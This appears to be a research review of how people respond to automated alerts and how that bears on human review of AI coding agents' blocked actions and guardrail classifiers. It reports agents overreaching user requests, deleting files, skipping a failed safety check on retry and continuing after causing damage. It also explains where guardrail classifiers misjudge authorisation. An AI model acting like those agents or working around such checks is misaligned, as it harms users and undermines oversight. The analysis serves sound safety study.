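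Neither interruptions nor longer cases, with eight drugs instead of three, made a difference. Even without alerts, participants did not miss significantly more dangers in the longer cases, so those cases may not have been hard enough to test whether difficulty matters.

The students overrode 36% of the false alerts and only 8% of the correct ones, so they were not simply obeying. Those who overrode a false alert often mentioned that the reference listed no such interaction. Those who overrode a correct one commonly said that the patient usually took the drug or had the condition it treats. These are reasons to want the drug, but they don't address the warning. Similarly, a user who releases a blocked deletion because they asked for a job to be cancelled hasn't addressed the reason for the block.

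Real prescribers might behave very differently. These students had little experience, their decisions could not harm anyone, and they had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, although half of the cases with alerts included a false alert.

### Physicians with advice from language models

Newer trials use advice that reads more like a colleague's opinion than an alarm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

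Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original ones. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than these average differences.

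The trial did not include physicians working without AI, so the gap mixes two effects. Wrong advice may have led some physicians away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have made. Others may have been unable to solve the case alone and lacked the correct answer that the control group was shown. Only the first effect is automation bias. Lyell and colleagues could separate the two because their students also prescribed without alerts. Comparing only their correct and incorrect alerts would have put the rise in missed dangers at 70 percentage points instead of 29.

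A follow-up trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colours may have prompted physicians to think harder about doubtful advice. Physicians may also have simply deferred to the three rating models instead of ChatGPT, which helps only when those ratings are right.

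*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate of deference. In this experiment, pathology experts judged whether a tissue sample was above or below a 25% threshold, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but the experts' estimates were less accurate when they were hurried.

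The 7% is not comparable with the 65% in the flight simulator, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. To measure deference, researchers need to count only cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with cited sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

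### When people resist

In those 48 cases, the physicians had also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When they found no support, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Supportive sources were not randomly assigned, and physicians already inclined to agree with the model may have read its sources more generously. Still, the physicians clearly did not defer to every answer just because a machine had produced it, and they mostly gave way when they believed a source supported the answer.

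People can also resist a system when they have information it lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the report was labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

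A software fault gave some inputs the wrong values, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Caution alone doesn't explain the extra investigations, because social workers afterwards offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

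Staff who ignored the scores could also have produced this pattern, since the underscored families really were at higher risk. But the scores did influence them. Before the program was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have been labelled "mandatory". Afterwards, they investigated 71%. They seem to have used the scores without giving up their own judgement.

Staff were better at seeing a danger that the score had missed than at recognising that a flagged family was at low risk, which is the task that resembles reviewing a block. When the "mandatory" label was a mistake, they still investigated 57% of the reports, compared with 66% of all reports that carried the label. Scores that were too high made little difference to how staff treated a report, except in the top band, where they investigated fewer of the overscored ones. The need for a supervisor's approval may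 partly explain why staff did not reject more false alarms, and so may the thought of leaving a child in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could correct the scores. The staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which were often right even when the program had read them wrongly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. An agent's user has information similar to the call, because they know what they meant by "my job", but they may not have the experience. A user who has always left cluster commands to an agent has never learned to judge them alone, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same doubt about staff hired after the scores were introduced.

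Being able to check alarms also changes how people treat them. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could not check an alarm often ignored it when alarms were right half the time or less. In three further experiments, students could look at the data behind each alarm, though doing so took time from their other work. They ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. The workload from other tasks did affect the result, which suggests that a user running several agents at once may benefit less from the same logs and records than one watching a single agent.

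Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bustamante in which alarms were right 18% of the time, close to the 17% in the worked example for Claude Code's blocks. People who could check the alarms were better at telling true ones from false ones.

### Checks that could not have found the defect

People may learn nothing from checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

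Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or questioning the agent.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge could reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant did not realise what the evidence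 meant.

This was an error of omission, in which people treated a passed check as proof that the code was right. But a reviewer of a blocked action can run a useless check just as easily. In the cluster example, listing the jobs again would only confirm that the job exists, which was not in question. If the reviewer asked the agent whether it had the right job, it would probably give a confident yes either way. Neither result would be much more likely if the deletion were safe than if it were harmful, so by the release rule neither should change the reviewer's estimate. A reviewer who has done both may still feel they have been careful.

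Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Feedback may also have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of this improvement may have come from practice. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better, and their confidence hardly changed.

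Reviewers who uphold a mistaken block seldom learn of the mistake. The action doesn't run, nothing breaks, and the result looks the same as after a correct denial. Mistaken approvals are more likely to be discovered, because someone eventually notices the effect, such as a deleted job. Over time, reviewers could learn to deny too many actions, though no study has tested this.

A visible failure also made people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. The silent defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% is a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects in real work.

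### Approving prompts and deferring to blocks

In Anthropic's test of manual approval, testers let 86% of clearly dangerous commands through, but that doesn't necessarily mean they would also release most blocked actions. The prescribing students overrode only 8% of correct alerts. The same person can plausibly approve too many prompts and keep too many blocks, because both can come from accepting whatever verdict is on the screen. The implied verdict on a routine prompt is to proceed, since an agent has proposed the action and no check has flagged it, while the verdict on a blocked action is to stop.

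Approving a prompt or leaving a block in place can also be the easiest thing to do. Approval gets the agent moving again, and leaving a block in place in Claude Code's auto mode takes no effort. Mitchell and colleagues describe two other tendencies consistent with this behaviour. People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and they don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Blame may also matter, because a reviewer who releases a blocked action has overruled a warning and the log will record it, whereas approving a routine prompt is what everybody does.

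Hospital doctors override most alerts, an apparent exception to this pattern, but they often have good reason to think the alerts are poor. Doctors in the Seoul emergency department kept their order after 54% of the relevant alerts and 98% of the irrelevant ones. The prescribing students kept theirs after 8% of correct alerts and 36% of false ones. Users of agents could behave like either group, depending on how often their guardrail is wrong and how well they understand what it blocks.

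Suppose reviewers with each group's habits received 100 blocked actions, 17 of them harmful. In the table, a wrong denial counts as 1 unit of loss and a wrong release as either 5 or 50.

| Reviewers behave like | Wrong releases | Wrong denials | Loss if a wrong release costs 5 | Loss if a wrong release costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The students | 1.4 | 53 | 60 | 124 |
| The Seoul doctors | 9.1 | 2 | 47 | 457 |
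| Someone who denies everything | 0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

Almost all of the errors in the first row are wrong denials, so these reviewers defer far too much if every error counts equally. If a wrong release does 50 times as much harm as a wrong denial, their one or two wrong releases do more harm than all 53 wrong denials, and they would do better never to release anything. If it does only five times as much harm, the doctors' habit of overriding nearly everything gives the best result of the three. The rates come from drug alerts and would certainly differ for agents.

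No published experiment has measured these rates for blocked agent actions. Product logs can't provide them, because a user who considered a block and agreed with it looks the same in the logs as one who never noticed it.

A suitable experiment would show people the same harmful and harmless actions, sometimes as routine prompts and sometimes as blocks. If people refused harmless actions much more often when they appeared as blocks, they would be deferring to the guardrail. If they released harmful actions from blocks about as often as they approved them in prompts, the blocks would not have helped them catch harm. The experiment would also have to use actions like the job deletion, where the user has information that the guardrail lacks.

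## The facts that separate safe from harmful actions

The information a guardrail lacks is mostly about what the action will do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's account of its classifier's mistakes suggests that authorisation is harder to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, for example that a command would delete something or overwrite a branch's history, but it let the command run because it treated something in the session as permission.

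One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't say how many misses it examined, and its test set produced only nine, so "most" may mean a handful of cases.

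A check based only on an action's effects errs the other way, by blocking actions the user authorised. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that received the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed fewer harmful actions than the other versions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In Yang and colleagues' test with vague requests, Claude Code's classifier became far more accurate once a sentence stated which targets the agent could change, which suggests that authorisation is often the missing fact.

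Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's effects separately from whether the user authorised it, and a human reviewer could use much the same rules. For effects, the classifier should look at what will run. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script, and it treats a chain of commands as a single action. For authorisation, it should count anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who says "Can we fix this?" is asking a question, not authorising a fix.

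An action can pass on one of two questions, whether the user permitted it and what effect it would have, and fail on the other. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed an automatic safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The user wanted the deployment but had not agreed to skip the check. In another, the agent wanted to post a script to an outside code-sharing service for help with debugging. The effect was clear, but only the user could say whether the script was confidential. An agent can also have clear permission but misjudge the effect, for example if a user tells it to delete a test database and it picks one that other people share.

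### What the action will do

Reviewers often can't tell what a command will do from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies 31 unclear prompts among 290 reports of file damage. One asked the user to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

A command can also look complicated and do very little. When a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file, the approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, changed that one word and searched the result. The user could also tell Codex to stop asking for approval of that editing command, which would have allowed later edits they hadn't seen.

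A reviewer has to open setup.py to find out what it does. Auto mode's classifier can evaluate a script that the agent wrote during the session, but it doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent only read, so a reviewer can check a script that came with the project when the classifier can't.

The reviewer also needs to know how far the action reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a working attack, and 42% of these involved harm outside the project folder, such as to system files, personal files or login details. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31% were easy to reverse. Whether a backup exists can therefore affect the harm from a wrong release, and so the release threshold, far more than the wording of the command does.

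Asking the agent about the effect of its action is unlikely to help much. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The cases come from public complaints, security reports and social media posts, so they probably over-represent dramatic losses. They describe what goes wrong when agents do damage, but can't be used to estimate how often agents do it.

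Even a reviewer who understood every effect would miss many of these problems. In 130 reports, the agent took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 of them, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went too far, as when a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created and it deleted all the project's code. (Some reports fall into both groups.) In 27 it misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell normally reads "~" as the home directory. A reviewer who knew this could catch that mistake, but to catch the others they would have to compare the effect with the request.

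The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes and lists which files each command touched. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. After seeing the list, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the system left them for the user to accept or reject. Whether those changes were harmful depended on what the user had wanted. YoloFS also can't undo a leak, such as a password sent to an attacker.

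### Whether the user authorised it

Yan's experiment comes closer to isolating authorisation. Seven of the simulated assistant's 18 actions were overreach, and the prompts described effects in short, plain phrases such as "Read your recent bank transactions". A participant who approved the wrong action was therefore unlikely to have been confused by a technical command.

The first group decided on every action, while the second decided only on the ten that a language model referred to them. The model had judged each action from the user's request and a neutral description. The table gives the share of participants in each group who approved each case of overreach.

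| Overreach | Every action shown (34 people) | Model referred ten actions (44 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
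| **All seven** | **40.3%** | **46.1%** |

The phone call raises the averages a good deal. Without it, the first group approved 32% of the overreach and the second 40%. In the first group, the insurance, the deletion, and the looks at bank records and private messages each got approval from 12 of 34 people, although these actions differ greatly in how much harm they could do. With so few people, the true rates may well differ, but a plain description evidently did not lead most participants to treat a permanent deletion as much more serious than a $12 purchase.

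The second group had more reason to be suspicious. Yan had told them that the assistant would handle actions that seemed to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. The assistant referred all seven cases of overreach but only three of the 11 necessary actions, so overreach made up 70% of referred actions, compared with 39% of all actions. Yet these participants approved slightly more overreach than the first group did. The difference is too small to show that referrals made people less careful, but the result suggests that a mild sign of doubt does little to help people spot overreach when the prompt doesn't say what the doubt is about.

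Some of these approvals may have been genuine consent, and nobody had real money or messages at risk, but others are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in eight hypothetical cases. In a third group, which set its own rules, 56 of the prompts for overreach concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Seeing the action in context may have changed their minds, but the wording was also different. The earlier question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the later prompt said only that the assistant would read them, so participants had to notice for themselves that they hadn't asked. Yan did not test whether this difference mattered, though that would be easy to do.

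A third-party reviewer has to estimate what the user would want. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various situations, then trained a model to predict the answers. People's preferences were often similar, and the model was right 66.9% of the time without any of a person's own past decisions and 85.1% of the time with them. These were hypothetical choices about data, and a human reviewer might do better or worse than the model, but a reviewer would probably benefit from seeing what the user had allowed before. The reviewer would still need to interpret those approvals carefully, because an approval for one branch or file may not cover the next.

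### Why standing rules did not help

Users could in principle decide in advance what the assistant may do. Yan's third group, of 35 people, chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve or block each action (an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

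Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the action came up. They approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach they saw. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so a person had explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

The categories also described effects, and authorised and unauthorised actions can have the same kind of effect. The user had asked for a $35 ride to the airport but not for the $25 lounge pass, and a rule against spending money would block both. According to Yan's published counts, participants set only six "never" rules in the three categories that contained both kinds of action, and these rules blocked as many necessary actions as cases of overreach, 11 of each.

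Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any safe actions, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". That was reasonable, since they didn't know which actions would come up that day.

Nobody knows why this group approved more at the prompt than the others. People with strict rules saw fewer prompts, so more of the prompts went to permissive people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of the group's overreach went ahead even when the actions that "never" rules blocked are included in the total. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added some participants to this group later without random assignment, though the result was similar in the randomised part of the sample. Participants in all three groups reported high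 control over the assistant, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

### What practitioners say they check

Software practitioners say they use facts about both an action's effects and its authorisation. In a survey after their interviews, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners in detail about permission requests.

| What practitioners reported | Share | Mostly concerns |
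| --- | --- | --- |
| More comfortable granting read-only access | 98.1% | Effects |
| More likely to approve in an isolated environment | 82.2% | Effects |
| More likely to approve when the scope has clear limits | 81.3% | Effects |
| More careful with writing, deleting or extra privileges | 76.6% | Effects |
| Less likely to approve when the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% | Authorisation |
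| More careful when the request is unexpected | 63.6% | Authorisation |

These checks are mostly sensible, but read-only access is not always safe. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing on the machine, but the agent may send the contents elsewhere. In the analysis of file damage, 17% of the harmful incidents and working attacks were leaks of secrets. Many practitioners seem aware of this, since 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent would read and where the contents could go.

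An action's fit with the task is also weaker evidence of authorisation than it seems. A poor fit is a good reason for suspicion, particularly if planted instructions may have hijacked the agent. But when an agent exceeds its authority, the action usually does fit the task, because the agent is trying to help. For example, it might overwrite a branch's history to clean up a pull request, or call the airport while helping with a day of travel. If a harmful action and a safe one would both fit the task, the fit is little evidence either way. The reviewer has to look for words from the user that cover the specific action and its target.

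Permission to use a resource can also mislead a reviewer. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project, but the agent changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions created extra files and edited a project's description. Neither agent broke a technical limit, so a reviewer who checked only whether the agent had access would have approved both agents' actions.

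Practitioners may also check less than they say, as the survey relied on self-reports and nobody observed them at work. In it, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they check which file the request names, and a quarter said they focus on the command or the title. Although 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

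### Showing doctors the patient's test results

When reviewers lack a relevant fact, an obvious remedy is to show it to them. A six-month randomised trial tested this with 1,029 outpatient physicians in the United States. The alerts warned of drug combinations that can raise a patient's potassium. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and even stop the heart. Half of the trial used the ordinary alert, and the other half used one that also showed the patient's latest potassium level and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Patients counted as high-risk if either value was already raised.

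| Physicians who followed the alert | With test results | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk patients | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Other patients | 14.6% | 18.6% |

Providing the test results did not make physicians follow more alerts for the patients in most danger (p = 0.71). In *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients*, Horn and Hansten conclude that this information is probably not enough to change behaviour, and that alerts for potentially fatal interactions need to be more forceful.

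But when patients had normal results, physicians who saw those results followed fewer alerts (p < 0.01), which makes sense because the risk was lower. The difference suggests that at least some physicians read the alerts. Some apparently took a normal result as a reason to override, but a raised result didn't lead them to follow the alert. They may have already known about the raised potassium or planned to monitor it.

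The same could happen with blocked actions. If a block showed who owned a cluster job, users might release more deletions of their own jobs without refusing more deletions of colleagues' jobs. That would help if wrong denials were the main problem, but it would do little to prevent wrong releases, which are much more serious.

### Removing irrelevant alerts

Software can also use the patient's details to decide whether to show an alert. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) covers eight kinds of drug interaction alert that doctors at an Arizona hospital often overrode. Experts wrote a decision tree for each, using facts such as dose, age, test results and medical history. The tree for potassium supplements, for example, uses the patient's potassium level.

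Chou and colleagues then ran the trees on three months of hospital records. The drug combinations alone would have triggered 3,020 alerts, and the trees classed 1,584 of them (52.4%) as needing no special precautions. These included every alert for two combinations, 1,131 in total. Context sometimes confirmed that an alert mattered. For warfarin with antidepressants, the trees removed only 4 of 468 alerts and classed the combination as one to avoid in 368.

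Chou and colleagues tested the filter on old records, so the test doesn't show how doctors would respond to the remaining alerts. They also didn't measure whether patients came to harm when their alerts were removed. A filter that removes half of all alerts can still be dangerous if some of the removed alerts were important.

A hospital in Brussels tried filtering on much the same potassium problem as the American trial. Its old system warned doctors to avoid every drug combination that can raise potassium. The new one used the patient's recent potassium level to choose between that warning, advice to monitor potassium, and no visible alert. *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* reports that the number of alerts fell by 92.8% and the share that doctors accepted rose from 5.7% to 86.5%.

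Much of the rise in acceptance may have happened without any change in doctors' behaviour, because removing alerts they would have overridden anyway raises the acceptance rate. Out of 100 alerts under the old system, doctors accepted about six. Under the new system, only about seven of those 100 would appear, and doctors would still accept about six at the new rate of 86.5%. The hospital also changed its definition of acceptance to count monitoring a patient's potassium when the alert advised it.

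The study's estimate is too imprecise to support its researchers' conclusion that the filter preserved safety. They found no significant change in how often patients developed high potassium, but the odds ratio was 1.09 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 6.92, so the odds could have fallen by more than 80% or risen almost sevenfold.

The Dutch intensive-care trial provides better evidence, because it counted the drugs patients received. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan, under which nine units began without the new alerts and switched to them one at a time, a month apart, in random order. A panel of intensive-care doctors and pharmacists decided which interactions mattered in their setting, where staff monitor patients continuously and can manage some risks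 that would be unacceptable elsewhere. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the panel judged only 62% of the potential alerts clinically relevant. The software then stopped showing the rest.

After the change, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This is good evidence that the programme as a whole changed prescribing, but removing alerts was only part of it. Four of the nine units had not used the software's interaction alerts before, so they gained alerts. The plan also included training for every unit and two reports comparing its prescribing with the other units'. Injuries may not have fallen by a similar amount.

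### Why removing alerts may work better

The usual explanation is that doctors pay more attention when they see fewer irrelevant alerts. The Dutch result fits this explanation, but training and feedback alone could have produced it. Chou and colleagues also cite a hospital project that made 30% of its interaction alerts more specific to the patient and suppressed another 16.5%, after which the override rate fell from 93.9% to 46.8%. If the 30% and 16.5% are shares of the alerts shown, removing alerts that doctors overrode anyway could explain only a small part of that fall, so doctors probably responded differently to the remaining alerts.

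A simpler explanation is that a filter doesn't depend on anyone reading the fact or knowing what it means. In the American trial, the alert gave a potassium level, but physicians had to work out that it made the combination more dangerous. Chou and colleagues note that the trial's researchers thought stating the raised risk directly might have worked better. Physicians also still received all the alerts for low-risk patients, so the important alerts were no easier to pick out.

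The form of the alert also matters. In another trial that Chou and colleagues discuss, alerts for the same potassium problem used detailed patient information but did not interrupt the doctor. They had almost no effect, perhaps because doctors missed them. The trials also took place in different settings and measured different things, and none compared showing doctors a fact with using it to filter alerts. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to randomise doctors to ordinary or filtered alerts, each with or without the fact added.

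For agents, a filter of this kind would check more facts before blocking. In the earlier example, of every 10,000 actions, auto mode's full pipeline blocked about 8 harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones. If looking up the owner of a job or the contents of a script removed half of the wrong blocks and none of the correct ones, the share of blocks that were correct would rise from 17% to about 29%.

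The filter would have to be very accurate, though. If users would otherwise leave every block in place, removing 20 wrong blocks would prevent 20 wrong denials. But if a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong denial, letting through even one of the 8 harmful actions would outweigh that gain. Anthropic withholds command output from its classifier for security reasons, so a filter would also need to get these facts from a source that an attacker can't easily change, such as the cluster's own record of who submitted a job.

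Such a filter would also help more with checking an action's effects than with checking whether the user authorised it. A guardrail could look up a job's owner, just as a hospital can look up a potassium level. But if the user has two jobs running and says "cancel my job", the cluster has no record of which one they meant, so the guardrail would still have to ask them.

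## Whether explaining the guardrail's verdict improves decisions

When a guardrail leaves a decision to the user, it can explain why it blocked the action, which designers hope will help the user tell correct blocks from mistaken ones. In most experiments explanations did not help people do this, and in some they made people more willing to accept a wrong automated verdict. The explanations that did help mostly gave people something they could check.

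### Reasons and evidence

In the cluster example, the guardrail could display the rule behind the block, such as "deletes a resource the agent did not create", or a fact about the job, such as "the cluster's records list another user as the owner". The rule is a reason for the verdict, while the ownership record is evidence, because the user can check it and it would usually look different if the deletion were safe.

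Explaining why an action was blocked adds little to the block itself, because the same rule matches whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. The explanation can still show the user what to look up. Knowing which rule matched also helps if some kinds of block are right more often than others. In the test by Ji and colleagues, blocks on job cancellations were mostly right and blocks on service restarts almost never were, so a reviewer who knew this would treat the two very differently.

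Who wrote the explanation also matters. The guardrail's explanation supports the block, while anything the agent writes about its own action tends to support a release, because the agent chose the action.

### Explanations that make people agree

Most early experiments on whether people decide better when an AI explains its advice used AIs that were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI raises their scores, whether or not they have understood the explanation. These experiments seemed to confirm many researchers' assumption that explanations improve decisions, but the higher scores may only show that participants agreed with the AI more often.

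In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument.

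People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. With an explanation as well, they got 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. (On the book reviews it helped by about five points even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see those mistakes.)

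The LSAT explanations suggest how this can happen. One of the researchers shortened a textbook's explanations of the right answers, then wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. A participant who judged an answer by how well its explanation read would have had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the AI's confidence was low, another version also explained the AI's second choice. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve, probably because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

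Agreeing with a guardrail's block means denying the action. An explanation that only made reviewers agree more often would cause more wrong denials and fewer wrong releases. This could be worthwhile where a wrong release would be very harmful, but a designer could get that result more simply by not letting reviewers release the action.

One alternative to explaining the verdict is to make people think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such "cognitive forcing", for example making people wait for an explanation, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, and people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that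 forcing made people less willing to follow correct advice. Delaying every block message could therefore make decisions more independent without making them more accurate.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and reduced performance when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that draws on 420 papers, reports that combinations beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The two results are compatible because an AI can help people a good deal and still do better alone.

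Whether the reviewer or the guardrail knows more probably matters more than the average result. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people did, so letting people overrule it on those commands would probably do harm. But when a user says "my job", they know better than any guardrail which job they mean.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

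In one experiment, participants solved mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which took a long time to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

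A written version of the route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. A real AI could rarely offer such help, because it would have to locate its own mistake. The mazes also suited explanations unusually well, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake.

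Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier research and classify 24 as cases where the explanation did not allow verification. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they succeeded, but it was unclear whether the explanations contributed. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the combination beat both.

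The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. They classed some written arguments as verifiable and others as not.

They also note that checking an explanation may confirm an answer but not rule it out. In a maze, a proposed route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. Suppose the guardrail blocks the deletion because the job seems to belong to someone else, but the cluster's records show that it belongs to the user. The guardrail's reason was wrong, but the deletion may still be harmful, because the user may have meant a different job.

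### Fraud analysts and flagged payments

Reviewing online shopping payments for fraud is the closest professional parallel to deciding whether to release a blocked action. At one large retailer, a model scores each payment for fraud risk. The system automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high scores, and human analysts decide most of the rest. About 15% of the payments the analysts review are fraudulent, and in the worked example for Claude Code, a similar share of blocked actions (17%) are harmful.

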